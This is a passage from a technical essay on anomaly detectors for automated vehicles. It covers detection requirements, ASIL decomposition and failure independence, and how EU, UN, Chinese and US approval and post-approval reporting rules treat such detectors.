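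- Detection: the detector raises an alarm for at least 90% of the objects to which the driving function does not respond. It has to recognise them from at least 35 metres away, because the chain from camera to brakes described earlier uses up 11 metres and a stop at 4 m/s² takes another 24.
- False alarms: the detector causes no more than one needless stop in 100 hours. Hawkins likewise treats false detections as a safety problem.
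- Position: the detector locates the object accurately enough to show whether it is in the vehicle's lane. Hawkins allows an error of 1.2 metres for stop signs.
- Faults: if the detector stops working, the vehicle registers this and responds within the fault tolerant time interval.

The wording of the detection requirement is crucial because a detector can catch 90% of unknown objects and still miss too many of those it was added to catch, the ones the driving function misses. Suppose the vehicle encounters 1,000 unknown objects and the driving function misses 100 of them. A detector that catches 95% of the 1,000 misses 50. If those 50 are all among the 100, the vehicle fails to respond to 5% of the objects, five times the limit, even though the detector exceeds a 90% requirement.

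A summary metric can hide a similar gap. Hawkins combines the requirements on missed signs, false detections and position into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. At a fixed standard for position, a network that found 91% of stop signs and raised no false detections would score 0.91 and pass, although the original requirement is detection in 95% of frames. Hawkins does say developers must justify the threshold against each requirement it replaces.

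The developers can now set out the argument as claims with evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The requirements are strict enough | Hazard analysis, encounter rates from fleet data, crash data on severity |
| The detector catches 90% of what the driving function misses | Tests of both on the same objects, chosen by people outside the development team |
| The vehicle stops in time after an alarm | Track tests and measured worst-case delays |
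| A fault cannot silence the detector unnoticed | Fault injection and analysis of the hardware |
| The assumptions still hold in service | Fleet data on new kinds of object, false alarms and near misses |

Hawkins's network keeps its required precision up to a haze level of 0.5 on the scale used in the test. If a network fell short of its fog requirement, the developers could improve it or exclude dense fog from the ODD. The software that prepares the images can also reject those that are too dark or too noisy, and the vehicle could then go into a safe state. These limits work for conditions that the vehicle can recognise, but no comparable limit can exclude carpets.

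### ASIL decomposition and independence

Developing a whole driving function to ASIL D is difficult, so ISO 26262 lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement into two redundant requirements, which can have lower grades. The permitted pairs are C and A, B and B, or D and QM. Engineers put the original grade in brackets, so each half of an even split is written "ASIL B(D)".

The requirement can be divided only if each half can meet the original requirement without the other. A detector alone cannot do this, so it needs a path to the brakes that bypasses the planner it monitors. The two halves must also be independent, so that a failure of one does not cause the other to fail and no single cause can disable both. Two copies of the same software do not qualify, because both contain the same mistakes.

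The standard allows two independent elements graded B to meet a D requirement because one development error is unlikely to affect both. The grades are not probabilities, so they cannot be multiplied together. The limit on random hardware failures for the safety goal as a whole stays the same.

When a safety requirement is split between a function and a safety mechanism that monitors it, ISO 26262 recommends giving the mechanism the higher grade. In the usual doer and checker design, the complex driving function can then be rated QM(D) and the checker ASIL D(D). This suits a checker with a few simple rules. A learned detector used as the checker would have to meet ASIL D, the strictest grade, but the usual methods for ASIL D software check code against a detailed specification, which a neural network does not have.

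ASIL decomposition also applies only to faults. Two networks can meet every requirement for their ASILs and still both mistake the carpet for road. An argument under ISO 21448 that one network compensates for the other's insufficiencies also requires the two networks to be independent, and meeting an ASIL does not ensure that.

### Same camera, same data, same features

The effect of dependence is easy to calculate. If two components each miss an object with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss it is

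p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If each component misses 10% of encounters, both miss 1% of them when the misses are independent, 2.8% when the correlation is 0.2, and 5.5% when it is 0.5. Correlation increases the joint miss rate by a much larger factor when the target is strict. If each component misses 0.01% of encounters, both miss once in 100 million encounters when the misses are independent, but a correlation of only 0.01 raises this to about once in a million.

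When two networks share a camera, rejecting bad images, as in Hawkins's example, removes part of the dependence between their failures because the vehicle relies on neither network for those images. Rejection does not help when the image is sharp but the object looks like the road.

An anomaly detector has to share some training data with the driving network, because it must learn what kinds of input that network was trained on. Errors in the shared data can therefore affect both. If annotators labelled plastic sheets as road, the driving network learns to drive over them and the detector learns that they are normal.

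A detector depends most closely on the model it monitors when the two share features. Hodge and colleagues distinguish "filters", which are detectors built into the model, from "wrappers", which run a separate algorithm around it. A filter needs less computation, but its performance is tightly coupled to the model's. A wrapper can give independent predictions, although many wrappers work with only one model. Even a wrapper depends on the model if it reads the model's internal values, because information lost or corrupted in an early layer then affects both.

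Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which combine several model runs, insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation. They consider these methods suitable only for verification and for systems with low integrity requirements.

A learned detector that shares the driving function's camera, training data and features should therefore not be assigned any part of an ASIL D requirement. It can still contribute to the argument about insufficiencies if developers measure how many of the driving function's misses it catches, because this measurement accounts for the dependence. This requires a larger test. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 10% of the objects the driving function misses, it has to catch 29 out of 29. Since the driving function misses only one object in ten, developers need about 290 different objects to find 29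 that it misses. If they could assume independence, they could test each component separately with as few as 29 objects, provided that it missed none. Most of the reduction in testing from decomposition comes from assuming independence, so developers need separate evidence for that assumption.

The case for independence is much stronger when the detector has its own lidar, is trained on recordings from other drives and runs on a separate computer. Its developers may still have overlooked the same kinds of object as the developers of the driving system, especially if both teams worked from the same list of hazards. For the part of the safety requirement that needs high integrity, a simple rule, such as braking for any dense group of lidar points in the lane, is still easier to justify than a second neural network.

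### The roles of OOD detection in a safety argument

Hodge and colleagues propose using OOD techniques throughout development as well as in the vehicle. During specification, the developers define the ODD and what the detector has to achieve. During data collection, OOD techniques help them argue that the data are complete, relevant and accurate, for example by generating examples at the edge of the normal data or finding wrong labels. During training and verification, the techniques identify inputs on which the model is overconfident or has learned too little, and developers can use the results as evidence when deciding whether to release the software. During operation, the techniques detect single anomalies, gradual changes in the data and new scenarios. If a change is lasting, the developers have to return to the specification and update both the model and the safety case.

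This shows where evidence from OOD detection could enter a safety case, but some of the links are weak. For instance, Hodge and colleagues list generated images under "arguing completeness". Developers can use such images to fill known gaps, but not to show that no others exist. A generator trained on the existing data may also reproduce its biases, as Hodge and colleagues acknowledge.

The review is frank about other gaps:

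- Many studies treat "unfamiliar" as "unsafe" and a high detection rate as proof of safety. A system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%.
- Most research stops at the effect of unfamiliar data on the learned component. Safety cases tend to use general patterns that do not show how confidence in this component affects confidence in the whole vehicle.
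- The specification may not express what the developers intended. A detector that continues to learn after deployment widens this gap because its behaviour moves away from the version they specified.
- An object can differ completely in meaning from anything in the training data and still have a similar shape or texture, so its features look normal.
- Few papers report computing times, and even fewer consider the worst case.
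- Large pretrained models may already have encountered the supposedly unknown test objects, which makes their results look better than they are.

The missing link between component and vehicle matters most for the carpet. Without that link, developers cannot convert a benchmark score, however good, into the 1% limit on failures to respond. The detection requirement in the worked example supplies part of the link, because it counts only alarms that make up for a failure of the driving function. The review also calls for detectors that ignore irrelevant novelty, so that a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, for example, works normally under a black one.

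### Does an added monitor strengthen the case?

Schotschneider and colleagues argue for monitors that work outside the driving network and leave it unchanged. Such a monitor preserves the network's certification and compliance, requires no retraining, and can be added to an existing system. This helps when a new hazard appears after release, because developers can respond without discarding the test results for a network that performs well on everything else.

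But only the evidence about the network remains valid. Once an alarm can brake the vehicle, the vehicle behaves differently, so earlier tests of the whole system no longer fully apply. In Guerin and colleagues' simulation, for example, the car became far less available once it had a monitor, although its driving software was the same.

One objection to learned monitors is that developers add them because they cannot prove that the driving network is safe, yet they usually cannot prove that the monitor is safe either. The safety case then contains two unproven components and a claim about how they interact. Hodge and colleagues lend this objection some support, noting that neural networks have no theoretical performance guarantees and that there has been little work on verifying OOD detectors for safety-critical use. A service record also takes a long time to build. ISO 26262 allows a "proven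 in use" argument, but retraining a network weakens it because the new version may fail on different objects.

The evidence developers need for an anomaly detector depends on its role in the safety case. If the driving function meets its requirements without the detector, they only have to show that the detector does no harm. If they use the detector to justify a less capable driving function, they need full evidence that it meets its share of the requirements.

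A detector added as an extra precaution can still do harm, because a needless stop can lead to a rear-end collision. In the worked example, the detector prevents one collision in about 11,000 hours (0.001 × 0.1 × 0.9 per hour). Suppose one needless stop in 200 leads to a rear-end collision. With a false alarm every 100 hours, the detector causes one collision in 20,000 hours and is worth having. With a false alarm every 10 hours, it causes one collision in 2,000 hours, and the vehicle would be safer without it. The two effects balance at one false alarm every 56 hours if all the collisions are equally serious.

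Most safety cases for an anomaly detector would depend on three results. The first is how many of the driving function's misses the detector catches, measured by running the same test with and without it on objects that neither development team chose. The second is the rate of needless stops, measured by running the detector in ordinary traffic without letting it control the vehicle. The third is whether a crashed or overloaded detector can disturb the driving function, which fault injection would show. Developers have to repeat the first test whenever they retrain either the detector or the driving network.

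## Legal approval and reporting after approval

A company that sells an anomaly detector for robotaxis cannot get it approved separately from the vehicle. EU authorities approve the ADS as part of a vehicle, and the 2026 UN regulation covers the "approval of motor vehicles with regard to their Automated Driving Systems", according to the UN treaty notice (2026). In the United States, manufacturers certify the vehicle themselves. The detector matters legally only because it helps the manufacturer show that the vehicle meets the legal requirements.

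The UN rules do not yet allow even a complete ADS to be approved separately from the vehicle. In October 2026 the UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency presented a paper with first ideas for approving an ADS as a "separate technical unit", using tyres, lighting and glazing as precedents. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would spare suppliers repeated assessments for different vehicle types. The paper also warns that the requirements are hard to divide, that companies might withhold information, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A detector would be even harder to approve separately. In the earlier worked example, the detector had to catch 90% of the objects that the driving function missed, and nobody can test that without the driving function.

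The manufacturer is responsible for a detector it buys. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amends the 2022 regulation, requires the manufacturer to make safety management arrangements with every organisation that helps develop, build or deploy the automated driving system, including suppliers.

### European duties that require detection

An automated driving system could hardly meet several of the performance requirements in the European Commission's 2022 regulation without some form of anomaly detection, although the requirements do not prescribe an anomaly detector.

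| Duty of the ADS | What it has to detect | What the manufacturer has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to relevant objects and events | Debris, lost cargo, accidents, road works, police officers | From what distance, and how reliably |
| Recognise the limits of its ODD | Rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings, type of road, area | Where the limits lie |
| Anticipate leaving the ODD | For example, fog that is getting thicker | How early the warning has to come |
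| Diagnose its own faults | For example, a dead radar or a frozen camera image | How quickly |
| Evaluate its ability to perform the whole driving task | Any loss of that ability | How to measure it |

The last duty comes closest to describing a runtime monitor. However, it appears under "failure scenarios", and a narrow reading would limit it to faults. The duty would then not cover an ADS that labels a roll of carpet as road.

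Manufacturers must also demonstrate "operational safety", which the regulation defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without a fault, such as false or missed detections. A risk is unreasonable if the overall level is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A vehicle could therefore miss some objects that a human driver would notice and still comply if it avoided enough other accidents.

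In the application form, manufacturers have to state their acceptance criteria, their test results and the uncertainty of those results. The authority can therefore ask how many different objects the detector's claimed miss rate is based on, and whether the developers chose them.

### Valet parking in unlimited numbers

Since 2022, EU manufacturers have been able to register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year. A March 2026 amendment lifts this limit for automated valet parking, in which a vehicle drives itself to and from a parking space. The limit still applies to robotaxis in a predefined area and vehicles on fixed routes between hubs. The European Commission started with parking because the technology was ready for mass production and UN rules on steering and braking now accommodate it.

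A new annex limits the vehicle to 30 km/h and requires it to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. This is stricter than the rules for faster driving, which allow for some unavoidable collisions. With a delay of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², a vehicle needs about 8.5 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 1.9 metres from 10 km/h. If a child could step out from between parked vans 2 metres ahead, the vehicle has to pass the vans at about 10 km/h or slower, however good its detector is.

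The tests are less strict than this requirement. They use the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. Testers place this object around the parked vehicle and then in its path, for example behind a curve, on a ramp or in the parking space. Because the manufacturer specifies the object, a company whose system overlooks a crouching toddler could specify a larger object and pass the basic test without revealing the problem. The duty to avoid all collisions would still apply, and the approval authority, which sets the pass and fail criteria, could demand further tests.

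If a vehicle only appears to have left its ODD, perhaps because of a brief positioning error, the annex also allows it to continue as soon as it confirms that it is still inside.

### Vehicles under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes many AI safety components as high-risk and sets requirements for their training data, records, accuracy and human oversight. The Act exempts products covered by vehicle type-approval law from nearly all of its direct obligations, even though a learned anomaly detector in a car seems to fit the high-risk category. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules, including those for automated driving.

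The developer of a detector for a type-approved car therefore does not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Act's requirements would apply to the detector only through future vehicle rules. The recitals of the March 2026 amendment do not mention the Act, although the amendment could have referred to those requirements.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted two closely related texts in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement under which each country incorporates the content into its own regulatory system, so it also suits countries without type approval.

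Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations notified the member countries on July 30, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation enters into force when that period ends, in late January 2027. UN News reported in June that the new rules would take effect in roughly one month, which is inconsistent with the six-month objection period.

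According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles, submitted the accompanying guidance document to the November 2026 session for consideration only and to the March 2027 session for possible adoption. The first applicants will probably have to work with a draft.

Under Regulation No. 185, a manufacturer has to produce evidence of several kinds:

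- A safety management system sets out how the company finds and controls risks from design to the end of the vehicle's service, and an audit checks it.
- Tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads show how the vehicle behaves. The manufacturer also has to show that its simulation tools are credible.
- A safety case connects the evidence to the claim that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk.
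- Monitoring and reporting continue after approval.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Assessors therefore judge the manufacturer's argument and can test parts of it themselves.

Coverage is central to that judgement. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs, which require the manufacturer to describe how it identified nominal, critical and failure situations, using recorded data, expert knowledge and random variation. It must then set metrics and targets for "reasonable" coverage of the ODD and its boundaries. Assessors examine the combined coverage from simulation, track and road tests, so if one kind of test leaves a gap, the manufacturer needs evidence from another.

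The passages Foretellix quotes support the conclusion that a large mileage is insufficient evidence without an account of what the vehicle encountered. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes further and concludes that miles driven are not evidence, but the passages do not support this and they include real-world testing. For an anomaly detector, coverage also has the limit described earlier, since a catalogue of roads, weather and traffic can be complete without including an object such as a roll of carpet.

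Assessors could help close this gap with their own tests. Under a European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they may choose scenarios based on the system description, the safety concept and the manufacturer's claims, and may run these tests in simulation. However, if they work only from the manufacturer's documents, they will probably overlook the same objects as the manufacturer. A track test with objects the assessors bring themselves would be a better check on the detector.

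It is also hard to define in law what an ADS must detect. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The experts noted that an annex already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and postponed the question of the definition.

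### China and the United States

China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told GRVA that the national rules follow the draft global regulation but add more detailed provisions. One example, described earlier, is the requirement that a Level 3 vehicle be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. Such a detailed rule is easier to test, but it gives little indication of how many unknown objects the vehicle may miss.

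In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a vehicle before sale. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, can investigate defects and require recalls after sale. The traditional standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, not the recognition of unknown objects. A vehicle without a steering wheel may need an exemption from some of these standards, and NHTSA has sought comments on interim guidance for such commercial exemptions.

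NHTSA's help in drafting the global regulation does not make it US law. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for comments on the regulation's technical merit, its compatibility with US standards and its effect on innovation. According to the notice, member countries should begin the process of incorporating all or part of an adopted regulation. A country that decides it cannot do so must give WP.29 its reasons in writing.

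NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and data reporting, and the comment period runs until July 31, 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A US manufacturer could therefore prepare the same safety case as a European one, but no authority would have to accept it before sale.

States control access to their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires commercial operators of driverless vehicles to obtain authorisation from its motor vehicle department. Operators must declare, among other things, that their vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition.

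| Rules | Who decides before deployment | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation of 2022, as amended | Approval authority | In force; unlimited numbers only for valet parking |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval authority | Entry into force expected in late January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Depends on national law | Adopted; each country has to incorporate it |
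| China's GB 44721:2026 | Chinese authorities | Applies to new types from July 2027 |
| US federal law | The manufacturer, by self-certification | Updated guidance on ADS will be voluntary |
| California and Texas | State agencies, by permit or authorisation | In force |

State agencies can act faster than the federal recall process. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the San Francisco crash, before Cruise recalled its software. But a suspension applies only in one state, while a recall covers affected vehicles nationwide.

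### What a missed anomaly leaves on record

An approved robotaxi's network might label the carpet as road, so that the vehicle drives over it at 50 km/h, hurts nobody and continues its trip.

The European Commission's regulation lists the occurrences that an ADS has to record. They include the start of an emergency operation, a detected collision, a request to a remote operator, a minimal risk manoeuvre and a failure. For each one, the vehicle stores the date, time, position and software version, and the reason where appropriate. The list does not include anomaly alarms or anomaly scores.

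If the robotaxi does not register the impact, it may record nothing about the carpet. A false alarm is much easier to find, because a needless stop can produce several entries, from the start of the manoeuvre to the request for help. An authority that relied on these records would learn more about a detector's false alarms than about its misses, and might push manufacturers to make detectors less sensitive.

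The records are also too coarse to reconstruct a fast sequence of events. Timestamps need only be accurate to within one second, longer than the 0.78 seconds between the pedestrian's landing and the impact in the San Francisco crash. The vehicle must preserve the order of events, but investigators would need the manufacturer's own sensor logs to see what the detector registered and when. When the required storage is full, new entries may overwrite the oldest, subject to the rules on how long data must remain available.

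A separate event data recorder stores information around a crash. Under UN Regulation No. 160, one trigger is a speed change of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If a 2,000 kg vehicle travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary person weighing 75 kg and the two move on together, the vehicle's speed changes by only

50 × 75 / (2,000 + 75) ≈ 1.8 km/h

A carpet would usually change it even less. Other triggers, such as airbag deployment, may still start the recording. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed that a new UN group explore more sensitive triggers and draft recorder rules for automated vehicles. The site lists the group's first meeting for November 30, 2026.

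### From one report to a recall

Under the EU regulation, manufacturers must notify authorities of safety-critical occurrences without delay, report within one month certain problems that need a remedy, and submit a general report every year. The carpet alone would probably not appear in any of these reports, since it caused neither injury nor serious damage.

The UN rules require manufacturers to look for patterns as well as crashes. Collisions count as critical occurrences, and the draft guidance sets thresholds for them (GlobalAutoRegs). A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would also make systematic or repeated departures from the driving requirements reportable. GlobalAutoRegs' *Clarification on reporting of unreasonable risks to safety* describes another category, which covers performance limitations that go beyond expected variability and affect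 the driving task. Ten incidents involving carpets in a month could therefore be reportable even if a single incident was not, provided that the company notices them.

Near misses could provide earlier warning. The European Commission tested possible indicators on a US dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUROC of 0.832. These results are encouraging for ordinary traffic conflicts, but a vehicle can calculate either indicator only for an object it has detected, so neither would reveal the carpet.

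In the United States, NHTSA's standing order on crash reports, as amended in 2025, gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, including those with a death or an airbag deployment. Less serious crashes go into monthly reports if they meet the order's criteria. A manufacturer must also notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that its vehicles have a safety defect. This deadline runs from the determination rather than from the first event, so a company that takes longer to recognise a pattern also notifies NHTSA later.

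Waymo issued a recall after one of its robotaxis drove into floodwater in Texas, an unusual scene that exposed a defect. It first restricted where and in what weather its vehicles could drive, then worked on a final remedy. This order makes sense because a company can usually impose such restrictions much faster than it can develop and test new software.

A recall can occur without a crash. Waymo's later recall over closed lanes followed 11 incidents, none of which involved a collision or an injury. A company can deliver the remedy as a software update, without bringing the vehicles into a workshop. NHTSA does not have to approve the update before the company installs it, but can investigate if the defect persists. An update can therefore reach the whole fleet quickly, even if it does not adequately fix the defect.

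### When a new threshold needs new approval

In Europe, the same update could require the approval authority's consent. UN Regulation No. 156 requires the manufacturer to assess, before an update, whether it affects an approved system. If the change affects the basis of the approval, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval. Under the regulation, approval-relevant software also has its own identification number, so that authorities can tell which version a vehicle is running.

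An alarm threshold is only a number in this software, but it can change how safe the vehicle is. In the worked example, the driving function misses 10% of unknown objects and the detector catches 90% of those, which leaves the permitted 1% without a response. Suppose passengers complain about needless stops, and the company raises the threshold. The needless stops fall by half, but the detector now catches only 85% of the driving function's misses. The vehicle then fails to respond to

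0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%

of unknown objects, and the risk exceeds its limit by half. The company has retrained no network and changed no sensor, but its safety case no longer holds.

The regulation does not state how large such a change may be, but a manufacturer can reasonably judge the change by what the threshold controls. If the threshold only determines which recordings the vehicle saves for its developers, changing it should not affect the approval. If it triggers requests to a remote operator, the manufacturer should show the authority the new conditions for those requests, because its application described the old ones. If it triggers braking or a minimal risk manoeuvre, the manufacturer should treat the change as relevant to approval unless new tests show that the vehicle still meets its acceptance criteria.

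Frequent updates make this burdensome. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed letting manufacturers update models without a new approval if they have an audited management system for AI that covers data, model development, testing and changes. This would let a company correct a dangerous blind spot sooner. However, an audited process can still produce a worse detector, as the threshold example shows, so the proposal would be safer if each new version had to pass a fixed set of tests.

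GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether systems that use a single network for the whole driving task need specific requirements, because their decisions are hard to trace and reproduce. Such a system may have no separate threshold for an authority to examine, and retraining it to handle carpets could also change how it responds to cyclists.

### Rules without a numerical bar

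There is a strong case for outcome-based rules for anomaly detection. If a law prescribed 50 test objects, developers would train on those 50, and the results would be poor evidence of how their systems handle unknown objects. A law that prescribed a particular sensor or scoring formula would soon be out of date. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, supported the draft global regulation's focus on performance-based requirements for ADS.

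One objection is that nobody knows in advance what performance is sufficient. The UN rules require an ADS to match or exceed a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that manufacturers explain how they determine that level, with no method presumed better than another. One company might compare crash rates and another model how quickly a good driver brakes. Neither method necessarily shows whether the vehicle recognises a carpet as well as a person would.

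The drafting history partly supports this objection. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that a European Commission proposal changed the guidance on scenario selection and fallback tests by removing references to statistical methods for choosing sample sizes. Manufacturers are instead encouraged to justify the number of scenarios they chose. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the UK found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provision.

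Two manufacturers could therefore present very different evidence. One might test its detector on 29 independent objects without a miss, which shows with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 10% of such objects. The other might test 299 without a miss, which shows with the same confidence a miss rate below about 1%. Each could call its evidence sufficient, though a strict authority might reject the smaller test. But countries that apply Regulation No. 185 recognise each other's approvals, so if a more lenient authority accepted the smaller test, the vehicle could be driven in the other countries too.

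A minimum standard for the test evidence is more practical than a legal limit on deaths per hour, because no manufacturer can drive 30 million hours before approval to show that it meets such a limit. Authorities could keep a changing collection of test objects secret from developers, publish the number of independent trials and how many misses are permitted, and leave the design of the detector to the manufacturer. They would have to choose different limits for different speeds and roads, and the result would cover only the kinds of object in the collection. Authorities could still use it to compare two detectors before approval. The records required after approval do not allow this comparison if they omit the objects that the vehicles never noticed.
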